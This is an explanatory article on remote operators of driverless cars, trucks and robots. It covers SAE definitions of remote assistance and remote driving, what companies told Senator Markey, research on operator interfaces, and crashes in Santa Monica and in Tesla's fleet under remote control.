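# Remote operators taking over driverless vehicles, drones and field robots

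## What remote operators do and the terms used for it

Remote operation is the support or control of a vehicle or robot by a person who is somewhere else. Companies that run driverless taxis, trucks, delivery robots and drones employ remote operators because the onboard automation cannot yet handle every situation. Some operators respond to requests for help from a machine that continues to drive itself, while others steer and brake it over a wireless link. The difference has become a subject of public dispute. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which wrote to seven companies in February 2026, says their use of remote operators raises questions about how autonomous the vehicles really are.

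### An ordinary session

A robotaxi reaches a construction site where cones in an unusual pattern close a lane, but its software cannot determine which one. The car stops and sends a question to an operations centre. A person there opens the exterior camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, rewinds the video to see how the situation arose, and answers that the cones close the right lane. The software combines this answer with its own information about the road, checks that the left lane is clear, and drives on.

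The robotaxi company Waymo uses the question about the cones as its example in *Fleet response* (2024), an account of its remote staff. Driverless trucks raise similar questions. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an "unusual road closure" as a case for human judgment. A session is the whole contact, from connection to release. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that a session typically lasts seconds.

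### The automated driving system and its task

The hardware and software that drove the car to the cones are its automated driving system, or ADS. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016, defines the term. SAE, an association of engineers, wrote J3016 jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. An ADS must be able to perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis, though perhaps only under certain conditions, such as particular roads or weather. Those conditions are its operational design domain. J3016 is a voluntary vocabulary that sets no safety requirements, but companies rely on it when they explain to legislators what their staff do.

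The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) follows J3016 in listing its parts as steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous to others where needed. Choosing the route is not part of the task, so a dispatcher who sends a robotaxi to a different street is not driving it. A person who brakes it remotely is doing part of the driving, even if software steers.

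When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state such as being parked on the shoulder. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and at Levels 4 and 5 the ADS must reach that state without a human driver. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) finds the term ambiguous. An automated pullover, the example in Zoox's letter, clearly fits. It is less clear whether a robotaxi that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for an answer also fits, because other drivers may not consider the risk minimal. J3016 has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", and gives stopping in the lane as an example.

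### Assistance and driving in the SAE standard

Most of the literature starts from two definitions in the 2021 edition, which Shi and colleagues reproduce. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" by a person elsewhere to a driverless vehicle with an ADS, so that the trip can continue when the ADS cannot manage a situation. Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all of the DDT" (the dynamic driving task) by a remote driver. It includes braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear, as well as taking over the task when the automation fails.

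In a 2021 interview in SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, the chair of the committee behind J3016 applied both definitions to a stuck vehicle. A person in the operations centre could watch the cameras and drive the vehicle past the obstacle with a joystick linked to its steering and brakes, which is remote driving. If the person instead sent instructions and the vehicle made the pass itself, that would be remote assistance. The chair classed the vehicle as Level 3 in the first case and Level 4 in the second, so a company's choice of method affects how much autonomy it can claim.

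Some would classify the joystick case differently. A working group on teleoperation research, whose terms Shi and colleagues adopt, describes Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles that request a remote driver when they get stuck. In September 2026, SAE issued a new edition of J3016, whose plain-language summary describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions in which human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". Under that wording, a vehicle that stops safely by itself and needs a remote driver only to get moving again could arguably still count as Level 4. The companies' letters and Shi and colleagues' paper predate the new edition and use the 2021 terms.

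Company practice also does not quite fit SAE's definition of assistance, which covers situations the ADS cannot manage. Waymo's letter describes requests that the ADS sends even when it can confidently proceed. The company says the ADS usually resolves the issue before an agent replies.

Other sources use different names for the same activities. The industry association 5GAA calls assistance "indirect control" and driving "direct control". "Remote management" covers driving, assistance and monitoring in one United Nations discussion paper, but only non-driving work such as dispatching in a 2022 survey by Daniel Bogdoll and colleagues. SAE avoids "teleoperation" because its use in the literature is inconsistent. In robotics, a "teleoperator" is the machine, not the person controlling it. Job titles also vary. In its letter, Motional denies using "Remote Assistance Operators" but then describes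 its "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents, who approve or suggest plans for its cars.

### Monitoring and intervention

Surveys often list remote monitoring as a third activity. Bogdoll and colleagues use the term for observing and assessing the data a vehicle sends about its surroundings, location or state, without influencing how it moves. Shi and colleagues do not treat it as a separate form of remote operation. They argue that people monitor well only when they know what to detect and react to, so monitoring is part of assisting or driving.

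Maria-Magdalena Wolf and colleagues proposed the newer term "remote intervention" in 2025 for commands that override the ADS and change a vehicle's movement, status or conspicuity without amounting to driving it. An operator might release a waiting vehicle, order a safe stop, switch the vehicle off or sound its horn. Unlike a remote driver, the operator does not perform the driving task on a sustained basis, so sounding the horn once counts as intervention, but steering and signalling through a junction counts as driving. The distinction from remote assistance is less clear. In the 2026 paper, of which Wolf is the second author, deactivating a defective vehicle is an example of remote assistance.

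### Where the human's input enters the vehicle

SAE's definitions are based on what the person provides or performs, while Shi and colleagues look at what the vehicle does with the person's input.

A driverless vehicle's processing can be divided into three stages: sense, plan and act. In the sense stage, cameras and laser scanners deliver raw data. Perception software uses the data to locate the vehicle and identify the objects around it, and a prediction module estimates where those objects will go. In the plan stage, a behaviour module chooses an action such as waiting or overtaking, a path module finds a collision-free line for that action, and a trajectory module sets the speed along the line. In the act stage, a controller keeps the vehicle on the planned trajectory by sending commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

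If the vehicle processes the operator's input only at the sense or plan stage, the session is remote assistance and the automated driving system (ADS) still performs the dynamic driving task. If the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, which is the act stage, the operator is driving.

In the session at the cones, "the right lane is closed" corrects the car's picture of the road, so it enters at the sense stage. Permission to overtake a parked truck would enter at the plan stage, as would a path the operator draws on a map, which the ADS can still check, replan or refuse. A brake command sent directly to the brake controller enters at the act stage.

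This test does not depend on the equipment the operator uses. Shi and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to show whether to go around the dark patch or over it. The software uses those movements as guidance on how to handle the patch, but they do not directly steer the vehicle. This is therefore remote assistance, although it would look like driving to a visitor in the control room. The test is more precise than SAE's wording, but it depends on the design of the vehicle's software, which a regulator or a senator cannot see without the developer's cooperation.

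The label "assistance" also does not guarantee that the ADS can prevent a collision. If the vehicle has detected an object and stopped, and the operator marks the area as drivable, the ADS may disregard the object and move into a place it would not have entered on its own. It is then outside its operational design domain, where its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. Shi and colleagues still class this as assistance because the ADS does the driving. But they require the operator to monitor the vehicle continuously in such cases, whereas inside the operational design domain they allow the operator to stop monitoring after answering.

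### Whole trips and single events

A person can also drive a vehicle remotely for an entire trip, with no ADS active and nobody on board available to drive. Shi and colleagues, following the working group, call this continuous remote driving. In event-based remote driving, an ADS drives until it reaches a situation it cannot handle and requests a remote driver, who drives past the difficulty and then hands the driving back to the ADS.

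Only event-based remote driving involves a takeover, the moment and process in which a person assumes a task the machine was performing. Unlike a continuous remote driver, who has watched the road since the trip began, an event-based driver enters a situation already under way, usually one the automation has failed to handle.

### Situation awareness and latency

Taking over partway through a situation is hard because the operator lacks situation awareness. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divides this into three levels: noticing what is in a scene, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. At the construction site, an operator might notice a worker near the kerb, realise that the worker is directing traffic, and expect the oncoming cars to move first.

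Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and operator. One-way latency covers a single direction, such as a video frame travelling to the operator's screen. Round-trip latency covers both directions, so it is the shortest time in which the vehicle can receive a command based on what its camera recorded, excluding the operator's reaction time. Waymo's letter reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If both directions take equally long, the round trips take about 300 and 500 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels roughly 4 and 7 metres.

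These figures leave out the time a person needs to look at the scene and reply. When Markey asked the companies about "latency", he meant a longer span, from the vehicle's request until a human begins to interact, plus the time from the human's input until the vehicle carries it out. Waymo gives only "a matter of seconds" for the full exchange, from request to answer.

### How a remote takeover differs from one in the driver's seat

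When the automation in a Level 3 car alerts the person at the wheel, that person must start driving. They may have been reading, but they have been in the car along the way, can look out of every window, and can feel the car brake and lean.

A remote operator usually hasn't been watching a vehicle before being asked to help it. According to Waymo's letter, its agents watch no particular vehicle. They answer a request from one car, then return to a pool to wait for the next. Tesla's operators connect only when internal software assigns them a case. Zoox's staff do monitor the company's fleet, but this is very different from following a single car along a street, and they too get involved only on request. Waymo's agents can rewind the video to see some of what they missed, but this takes time.

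The operator's chair does not move with the vehicle, so the operator has to judge speed and road surface from pictures and readouts, without the physical sensations a driver on board would have. The vehicle compresses its sensor data and sends it over a network to the workstation, which decodes it and may alter it for display. The operator's input returns in a similar way. A delay or a dropped connection can interrupt the exchange at any point.

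The vehicle is usually standing still when a remote operator connects. Motional says in its letter that most of its sessions take place with the vehicle stationary or at very low speed, and Tesla lets its operators begin direct control only from a standstill. A driver in a Level 3 car, by contrast, may have to resume control at motorway speed. A stop removes much of that time pressure, but it doesn't show the operator what happened before the connection opened. The vehicle may also start moving again. Waymo's ADS keeps making its own driving decisions while a request is open, so a car that was waiting when the agent first saw it may be moving by the time the answer arrives.

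## How a stopped vehicle asks for advice and uses it

### What prompts a request

A remote assistance session begins when the vehicle's software detects a condition that its developers have chosen as a reason to ask for help. Motional's letter to Markey describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, stops, and sends a request. May Mobility runs driverless vehicles for transit authorities and ride-hailing firms. Its vehicles ask before doing anything outside their pre-approved driving behaviour, so a vehicle may already have a plan and need only permission. Some of Waymo's requests have little to do with driving, such as checks on whether the car is empty or clean.

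The letters contain almost no figures on causes. The nearest public data come from California, where companies testing automated cars report each time the automation disengages. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024), by Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, draws on an analysis of the reports from December 2020 to November 2021. Of 2,629 disengagements, 708 came from errors in detecting objects, 669 from errors in planning a path, and another 705 from problems with locating the vehicle, planning its trajectory or detecting lanes. The researchers judged that a remote operator could in principle resolve all these kinds of problem, but not the 137 actuator failures or the 135 failures of software components. A disengagement is not the same as a request for advice, and the cars have improved since, but these figures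 may help explain why developers build tools for correcting what a car perceives as well as where it goes.

The only figure in the letters comes from Motional. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car past an unusual static obstacle. By March 2026 the share was about 6%, a drop the company attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. Motional gives no totals, so the drop could reflect fewer requests about static obstacles, more requests of other kinds, or both. If the number of other requests had stayed the same, requests about static obstacles would have fallen by more than 99%. If the total had stayed the same, other requests would have risen more than ninefold. The actual change could lie between these two cases or outside them.

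### While the request is open

Motional's cars usually stop before asking for advice. A truck on a freeway has fewer places to stop, and Interiano writes that Aurora designs its trucks to remain safe even if nobody replies, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

Waymo's software keeps working on a question after sending it, and according to Waymo's letter it resolves a "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. Waymo treats the underlying numbers as confidential. If the claim is right, a count of requests greatly overstates how often Waymo's cars depend on people, and agents mostly answer the requests that the software could not resolve in the seconds available, which are probably harder than average.

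Waymo's system looks for an available agent certified for that type of request. Agents take a separate test for each type and can open only the tools they have qualified to use. The most complex cases go to the Event Response Team, a group of senior agents in the United States. If an agent logs out for a break, the system passes the work to someone else. Zoox, which calls its agents "tacticians", can move sessions from one centre to another, and it takes robotaxis out of service when tacticians have too much to do.

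Once connected, a Zoox tactician can access the vehicle's sensor data, including sound, and its planned actions. Motional's cars send an explanation of the situation and a proposed plan, along with views from the exterior cameras and sensors. Motional's agents cannot see or hear inside the cabin. Showing agents the car's plan is useful because they cannot tell from camera pictures alone why a car has stopped. Brecht and colleagues argue that an operator who corrects a car's perception needs the raw sensor data, the car's current model of its surroundings and data from its planner. With all three, the operator can tell whether the car has misperceived the street or has perceived it correctly but found no way through.

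### The forms an answer can take

In the narrowest form of advice, a remote agent answers a question about something in the scene. A Waymo car in Austin sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agent mistakenly answered "No", and the car then passed the bus.

The closest research term is perception modification, one of six methods that *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes. The vehicle sends a list of the objects it has detected and a grid map of its surroundings. The operator views these in 3D with video laid over them and draws a polygon around the doubtful object. After the operator confirms the choice, the vehicle reclassifies the area inside the polygon as free space or as an obstacle. The vehicle still does all the planning,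 and it drives on if the change clears its intended path. The method suits a car that has stopped for an object that is not there or that it can safely ignore.

An agent has more influence when approving a plan. Motional's agents can accept a plan the car proposes, and May Mobility's agents can approve a driving choice the vehicle lacks authority to make alone. Researchers call a similar method interactive path planning, or collaborative planning in the later Munich work. As Majstorović and colleagues explain it, the software first generates branching paths outward from the vehicle, favouring smooth ones that do not cross lane markings. It then groups similar paths and shows the operator the best of each group, so the operator might choose between passing on the left and passing on the right. After the operator picks a path, the software adjusts it to keep clear of obstacles, and the vehicle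 follows it.

Sometimes the vehicle has no good plan, so the agent has to suggest one. Waymo describes three ways to do this, from least to most direct: marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane, and proposing a path. On a narrow, blocked street, agents guided a car to use private driveways, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, to make more room for a truck. A Motional agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get around a congested drop-off area. Zoox's tacticians can also suggest paths.

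Researchers describe two methods for guiding the vehicle along a path. In waypoint guidance, the operator clicks a series of points on a map or camera image, and software joins them into a path. The vehicle sets its own speed and may depart from the path in response to what it perceives. In trajectory guidance, the operator specifies both the path and the speed, and the vehicle follows them. Majstorović and colleagues class trajectory guidance as remote driving because the operator has taken over perception and all the planning. The boundary between remote driving and assistance is not fixed, though. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) built a version in which the operator draws the path with a mouse while the vehicle controls its speed and avoids collisions, and they call it assistance. None of the five companies describes a tool for setting the car's speed along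 a path.

An agent can also tell the vehicle to move aside or stop. Motional's agents may do this at an emergency scene or in an unusual road condition, and the ADS carries out the manoeuvre. This instruction may be less detailed than a drawn path, but it changes the vehicle's goal. Waymo also has a tool, never used outside training, for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph.

The five companies' letters describe broadly similar designs, with some differences in what agents can offer and in what happens without them.

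| Company | What the agent can provide | What the vehicle does with it | If help fails or does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Facts about the scene, a lane to use, a path | Uses, delays or rejects it | Looks for a safe place to pull over if the connection is unstable |
| Zoox | An assessment of the scene, a path | Determines whether and how to carry it out | Can pull over by itself |
| Motional | Approval of a plan, another path, an instruction to move or stop | Checks its surroundings again at the moment of execution | Reaches or keeps a safe stopped position; staff may go to the car |
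| May Mobility | Approval of the vehicle's choice, a suggestion | Accepts, adjusts, delays or rejects it | Not described |
| Aurora | Information or advice | Acts only if and when it finds a safe way | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |

Aurora gives the least detail. Its phrase, which is also SAE's, could cover anything from a yes or no to a complete path.

### Which form suits which problem

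Brecht and colleagues in Munich held a workshop where eight specialists in remote operation compared the six methods. The specialists watched videos of five situations that had stopped a simulated car, then scored each method for speed, the risk from a human mistake, resistance to network trouble, mental demand, and controllability, meaning how well the operator can judge a situation and respond to it.

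Perception modification ranked first for speed, resistance to network problems and low mental demand. Collaborative planning carried the least risk from human mistakes. Direct control with a steering wheel and pedals came last on every measure except controllability, where it came first. The specialists pointed out that operators generally cannot change their advice after sending it, even as the scene develops.

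The results also depended heavily on the situation. Perception modification ranked first or tied for first when bad weather made the car detect an object that was not there, when a badly parked vehicle confused it at an intersection, and when a double-parked vehicle blocked its lane. It ranked last at an unmapped construction site and at a left turn across busy traffic. Half the specialists thought it could not solve the left turn at all, because there was no perception error to correct. In both situations, the specialists preferred shared control, a form of remote driving in which software can override dangerous inputs.

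The construction site is the more surprising of the two, since cones are Waymo's own example of a problem that one answer can solve. But Waymo's agent only had to say which lane the cones closed, while the Munich car had to find its way through an entire changed road layout. This fits the group's conclusion that advice works best when the problem is static, visible and clearly bounded. The group recommended that developers provide perception modification and collaborative planning, with shared control for cases neither can handle. However, the evidence is expert opinion from people who watched the problems but did not operate a car through them.

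Colley and colleagues had 23 people aged 18 to 28, none with experience of remote control, guide simulated cars through motorway road works. Participants had 120 seconds to handle one to four requests that arrived together. Depending on the trial, they chose among paths the software offered, placed waypoints, or drew the path with the mouse.

Participants found choosing an offered path easiest, rating its workload at 6.1 on a 20-point scale, compared with 8.0 for waypoints and 9.7 for drawing. Its usability score was 82 out of 100, against 65 for waypoints and 58 for drawing. Participants also left stopped cars unattended for less time when they could choose an offered path. Part of the advantage came from needing fewer inputs. At the default zoom, a car needed at least three choices of path to get through the site, but seven sets of waypoints or ten drawn segments.

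The experiment left out network delay and assumed that the car could always find some possible paths and lacked only the confidence or legal authority to use them. May Mobility describes its requests in much the same way. The assumption does not hold when the car's planner has no sensible path to offer, which is when an operator most needs to place waypoints. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning* (2025) favours collaborative planning but notes that the method has to fit closely with the car's own software, so a tool built for one ADS may not work with another.

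### How the vehicle checks the answer

All five companies leave the final decision to the automated driving system. In Waymo's published example, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the proposed path. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space. The agent then proposes that it merge back onto the road, and it does.

The agent decided where the car should go, leaving the ADS to decide when. The cyclist had not yet entered the path, so the check must have used the cyclist's predicted position as well as the current positions of objects. This arrangement also protects against outdated information. Zoox says that if a tactician's pictures are out of date, the robotaxi will not act on guidance that conflicts with the actual scene. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands.

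Waymo tests every software release to check that its automated driving system works as designed, including that it refuses unsafe paths. But the cyclist video shows only one case, which Waymo selected, and none of the five companies says how often its vehicles reject or delay advice.

The check also depends on the vehicle's perception. When an agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the car can compare the proposal with its own detection of the cyclist. But when the car asks what an object is, it may have little to check the agent's answer against, and a wrong answer may lead it to disregard a real obstacle, as Shi and colleagues warn. The specialists in Brecht and colleagues' workshop noted that false detections are also a problem for collaborative planning. A car that stopped for a phantom obstacle may reject a good path for the same reason.

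### How a session ends

A Waymo agent's role ends once the software accepts the advice and the car proceeds. The specialists in Munich similarly assumed that an operator could disconnect immediately after correcting a detection or choosing a path, at least when the destination was close and in view. Shi and colleagues would require the operator to watch until the manoeuvre is over when it takes place outside the operational design domain, but none of the five letters mentions such a duty.

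Some sessions end with somebody going to the vehicle. Motional's car stays in its minimal risk condition until field staff reach it, and Waymo has roadside staff who can retrieve a car manually. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an incident in which a police officer moved the car. He got into the front seat after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to disengage the ADS and drive the car to a nearby parking garage. Waymo says the whole incident took less than three minutes.

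The companies keep records of sessions and learn from them. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations for its staff. Motional trains its software on the path plans that its agents have reviewed, together with data from the car, so that it might need fewer sessions in future.

### After a crash: Santa Monica

A collision calls for a different kind of session, because the car may have to stay where it is and people outside it may need help. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, then turned left onto 24th Street with nobody on board. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in the queue on the other side of the street and ran out between stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but struck her near its front right headlight.

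NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), mentions remote assistance only after the impact. This is consistent with Waymo's statement that it does not design assistance requests to help avoid collisions in real time. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the car's speed at contact below 6 mph. The girl it hit fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and the car stopped in its traffic lane.

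A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911. Later the agent directed the car to move to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived. In its account, Waymo said that "we called 911" and that the vehicle moved to the side of the road, but did not mention the agent's directions.

According to Waymo's letter, the ADS is designed to pull over after a collision with or without an agent's confirmation. In Santa Monica, though, the car first stopped in the lane, and a person was involved in moving it. Both accounts can be true if the software can pull over alone but waits when someone may be lying near the car, or if the agent acted first. NTSB does not give the time of the agent's directions or describe their form, so it is unclear whether the agent chose a spot, drew a path or approved a plan.

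The agent's other work did not involve the car's route. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the Event Response Team coordinates with emergency services and handles the steps after a collision. Its members also speak to riders and the police, arrange towing, and collect photographs and sensor logs for the reports regulators require. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, received Waymo's report on 28 January and opened a preliminary evaluation of the crash the same day.

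## How a person drives a vehicle from a distance

When advice does not get a stopped vehicle moving, somebody has to drive it. Most robotaxi companies send a person to the car. Tesla also lets a remote operator drive the car slowly to get it unstuck. A few companies, such as Vay in Berlin, use remote drivers for whole trips.

### The remote driving loop

In remote driving, the vehicle sends video over a network to the operator, and the operator's commands travel back the same way. Cameras on the vehicle typically record the street at about 30 frames per second. At that rate, a single high-definition camera produces roughly 1.5 gigabits of raw video per second (1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at 24 bits each). A mobile connection cannot carry that much data reliably, and a car has several cameras. An onboard encoder therefore compresses the video, largely by encoding only what has changed since the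 previous frame. The vehicle transmits the compressed video along with readings such as its speed and gear, and a computer at the operator's workstation decodes the video and shows it on screens.

The operator watches the video, decides what to do and moves a control. If the workstation has a steering wheel and pedals, software reads their positions many times a second and converts them into a steering angle and a level of acceleration or braking. Some workstations use keys or a joystick instead. A key is either down or up, so the software also has to set how quickly the wheels turn while the operator holds it. The commands use far less data than the video. When they reach the car, they go to the controllers for the steering, motor and brakes. The car moves, and its cameras record the result.

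A driver constantly makes small corrections, turning the wheel a little, seeing where the car goes and adjusting. In remote assistance the vehicle makes all these corrections itself, so a late answer from the operator usually only makes the vehicle wait. In remote driving the operator makes them, so a late or missing picture affects the steering.

### Direct control and shared control

In direct control, the vehicle carries out the operator's commands as they arrive, although it may cap the speed. In shared control, the operator still steers and brakes, but the vehicle's software predicts where each command would take the vehicle over the next few seconds and checks that path for obstacles using the vehicle's sensors. If the path is clear, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the software brakes, or chooses the steering angle closest to the operator's that keeps a set distance from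 the obstacle. Some designs also push back on the operator's steering wheel so that the operator feels the correction.

In the simplest version, the software corrects only the speed. A vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 9 mph (4 metres per second), with moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 2.7 metres. The software would have to begin braking at least that far from an obstacle, regardless of the operator's pedal input. It can do this without waiting for the network, using sensor data more recent than the picture on the operator's screen.

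Shared control depends on the vehicle's perception, but a vehicle often needs a remote driver because that perception has failed. If a car has stopped for an obstacle that isn't there, its software would block the operator too. The operator would then need a way to switch off the software's check, which would turn shared control back into direct control. The software can also miss real obstacles. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes two crashes in which Tesla's automated driving system drove into a metal chain across a parking lot entrance, at 6 mph in Austin in September 2025 and at 5 mph in Dallas in May 2026. A check that relied on the same perception would probably not have stopped a remote driver from hitting those chains.

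### A takeover at Tesla

Of the companies that answered Senator Markey, only Tesla says that its remote operators sometimes drive. In its letter of 26 March 2026, Tesla calls this a last resort for rare cases. The purpose of driving remotely is to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

Before driving the car directly, the operator has to try every other option. The operator can give the car advice, change its destination or a waypoint, reboot its systems, or "nudge" it a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. Tesla lists the nudge as a separate command from direct control.

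If none of this works, the operator can ask to drive. Operators must already have used a hardware-based login to connect to any vehicle. Before accepting driving commands, Tesla's system checks the quality of the connection and the health of the vehicle's systems, but Tesla does not say what standard either must meet. The ADS must then grant access. Tesla says in one answer that operators can take control only at 2 mph or less, and in another that direct input can begin only from a stationary position. The stricter condition would make the 2 mph limit largely redundant, but perhaps the system grants access while the car is still moving slowly and accepts the first driving command only after it stops.

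During the drive, Tesla's system holds the car to 10 mph and limits its acceleration. It may also withhold some functions depending on the car's situation. Tesla calls these limits a "safety envelope". Tesla does not mention checking the operator's commands against nearby obstacles, so the method it describes is direct control with a speed limit.

Tesla says little about how control returns to the automated driving system (ADS), except that an operator's direct input is always limited in scope and duration. The operator has to bring the car to a place where the ADS can drive again. The ADS must then determine the car's position and detect what is around it before pulling away. The handback is safest while the car is stationary, because a few seconds of confusion about who is driving do no harm then. Tesla logs every remote action and audits selected sessions each week.

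Markey had also asked Tesla how often remote sessions occur, how long the delays are, and what happened in any crash in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla answered none of these questions, although two of its cars had by then crashed under remote control. It said that parts of the remaining answers would reveal trade secrets.

### Companies that rule it out and companies built on it

Other American companies have designed their vehicles so that nobody can drive them remotely. May Mobility's agents have no access to the systems that control speed, braking and steering, and Motional says its automated driving system cannot cede driving authority to a remote operator. Aurora cites security in its letter, since an intruder cannot drive a truck that accepts no remote steering, braking or accelerator commands. Tesla relies instead on encryption and operator authentication to keep intruders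 out. The drawback of Aurora's design is that a truck that stops and cannot get going again has to wait for someone to arrive.

Waymo's unused tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road is a partial exception. It works only over a short distance and at fixed steering angles, so the agent, unlike Tesla's operators, cannot steer continuously.

Remote driving is central to Vay's car rental service. A remote driver brings an empty car to the customer, who drives it in the ordinary way, and a remote driver takes it away after the rental. Vay drove a car with nobody inside on public roads in Hamburg in 2023 and opened its rental service in Las Vegas in January 2024. Germany has since created specific rules for remote driving. Vay's remote drivers use a steering wheel and pedals. They don't have to manage a takeover, but they drive in normal city traffic, where a 10 mph cap would be impractical.

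The Chinese company Baidu, which operates the Apollo Go robotaxis, uses remote driving more like Tesla does. In 2020 it introduced a service that lets an operator take control of a car over a 5G network in exceptional situations.

### Tesla's crashes under remote control

The public did not learn of Tesla's first crashes under remote control until May 2026. Companies that run automated vehicles must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but Tesla had until then withheld its written accounts as confidential. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) gives Tesla's accounts of the first 17 crashes, including two in which a "teleoperator" had taken over. Electrek found a third case, in Houston, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) added two more from August.

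| Date and place | Situation before the crash | What the car hit | Speed | Marked "Remote" in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Stopped at the side of a street and would not go forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph | No |
| January 2026, Austin | Stopped; the safety monitor on board asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph | No |
| May 2026, Houston | Stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | Yes |
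| August 2026, Dallas | Stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph | Yes |
| August 2026, Austin | In an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster; no reason given for the takeover | The dumpster | 1 mph | Yes |

The fence crash is the only one of the five with a known injury. According to WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, the safety monitor had minor injuries and did not go to hospital. WIRED says the monitors were in the passenger seat during the first two crashes, while Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says they were behind the wheel. The difference matters because a person in the driver's seat could have braked.

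The crash into the fence is the hardest of the five crashes to explain. The operator accelerated, turned left towards the opposite side of the street, and drove over the kerb into the fence. In Dallas and in the Austin alley, the car had obstacles close on both sides, so a small misjudgment was enough to hit one. Tesla described the Houston stump as "hidden".

All five cars were moving below the 10 mph cap. A cap makes a crash less severe because a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car has about 20 times as much energy at 9 mph as at 2 mph. But a cap cannot stop an operator from steering into something. The three most recent crashes happened at 2 mph or less, which might reflect tighter limits, more careful operators, or narrower spaces, but five cases are too few to tell.

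### Checking the count of five

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter published on 24 November, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, five of them with a teleoperator at the controls. The reports to NHTSA support the count of five, with one reservation. Alvarez's set of 17 contains two such cases. Lambert had also counted five in October, when Tesla had 36 reports on file, so Motorhead's later total adds none.

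In four of the five cases, Tesla wrote that the operator took control or was in control. Its account of the Houston case is less clear. Tesla wrote that the car "was being supported remotely" out of the road and that the operator "continued to recover the vehicle", which probably means driving but could also describe a series of nudges. The "Remote" entry in the report doesn't settle the question, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines it to cover anyone outside the vehicle who is capable of remote driving, fallback "and/or assistance". Electrek nevertheless treats the entry as Tesla's confirmation that a person elsewhere was driving.

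Motorhead also points out that Tesla filed all five reports with its automated system "verified engaged", even though a human was driving. Both can be true because NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. If an operator took over 20 seconds before hitting a fence, the company would still correctly report the system as engaged.

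This rule may also leave a gap in crash reporting. If the ADS counts as disengaged once the operator takes over, a crash 40 seconds into a remote drive falls outside the reporting requirement. A car moving at a steady 10 mph covers about 134 metres in 30 seconds. That is far enough for many short rescues, but a slow manoeuvre with several stops could easily take longer. If Tesla regards the ADS as engaged throughout, there is no gap. The five reports are consistent with either interpretation.

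The damage threshold is less likely to exclude cases. Companies must report property damage above $1,000, and also smaller damage if their vehicle struck another vehicle or an object. This is why a federal crash database includes a touch at 0.4 mph.

### Why the reports give no crash rate

Every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Lambert writes, but the same would be true of any company's crash reports, because a remote drive that ends safely does not produce a report. If Tesla's operators drove cars 100 times, five crashes would mean one in every 20 drives. If they drove 10,000 times, it would be one in 2,000. Tesla has not published the number of drives, so nobody can calculate the rate, as Electrek acknowledged in an earlier article.

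The size of the fleet does not show how often a car needed a remote driver. WIRED put it at fewer than 100 vehicles in May 2026, while NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a review of a petition about speeding in school zones, estimated 1,000 in October. The reporting system does not collect the missing information either. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel, and that the agency does not adjust its crash counts for either.

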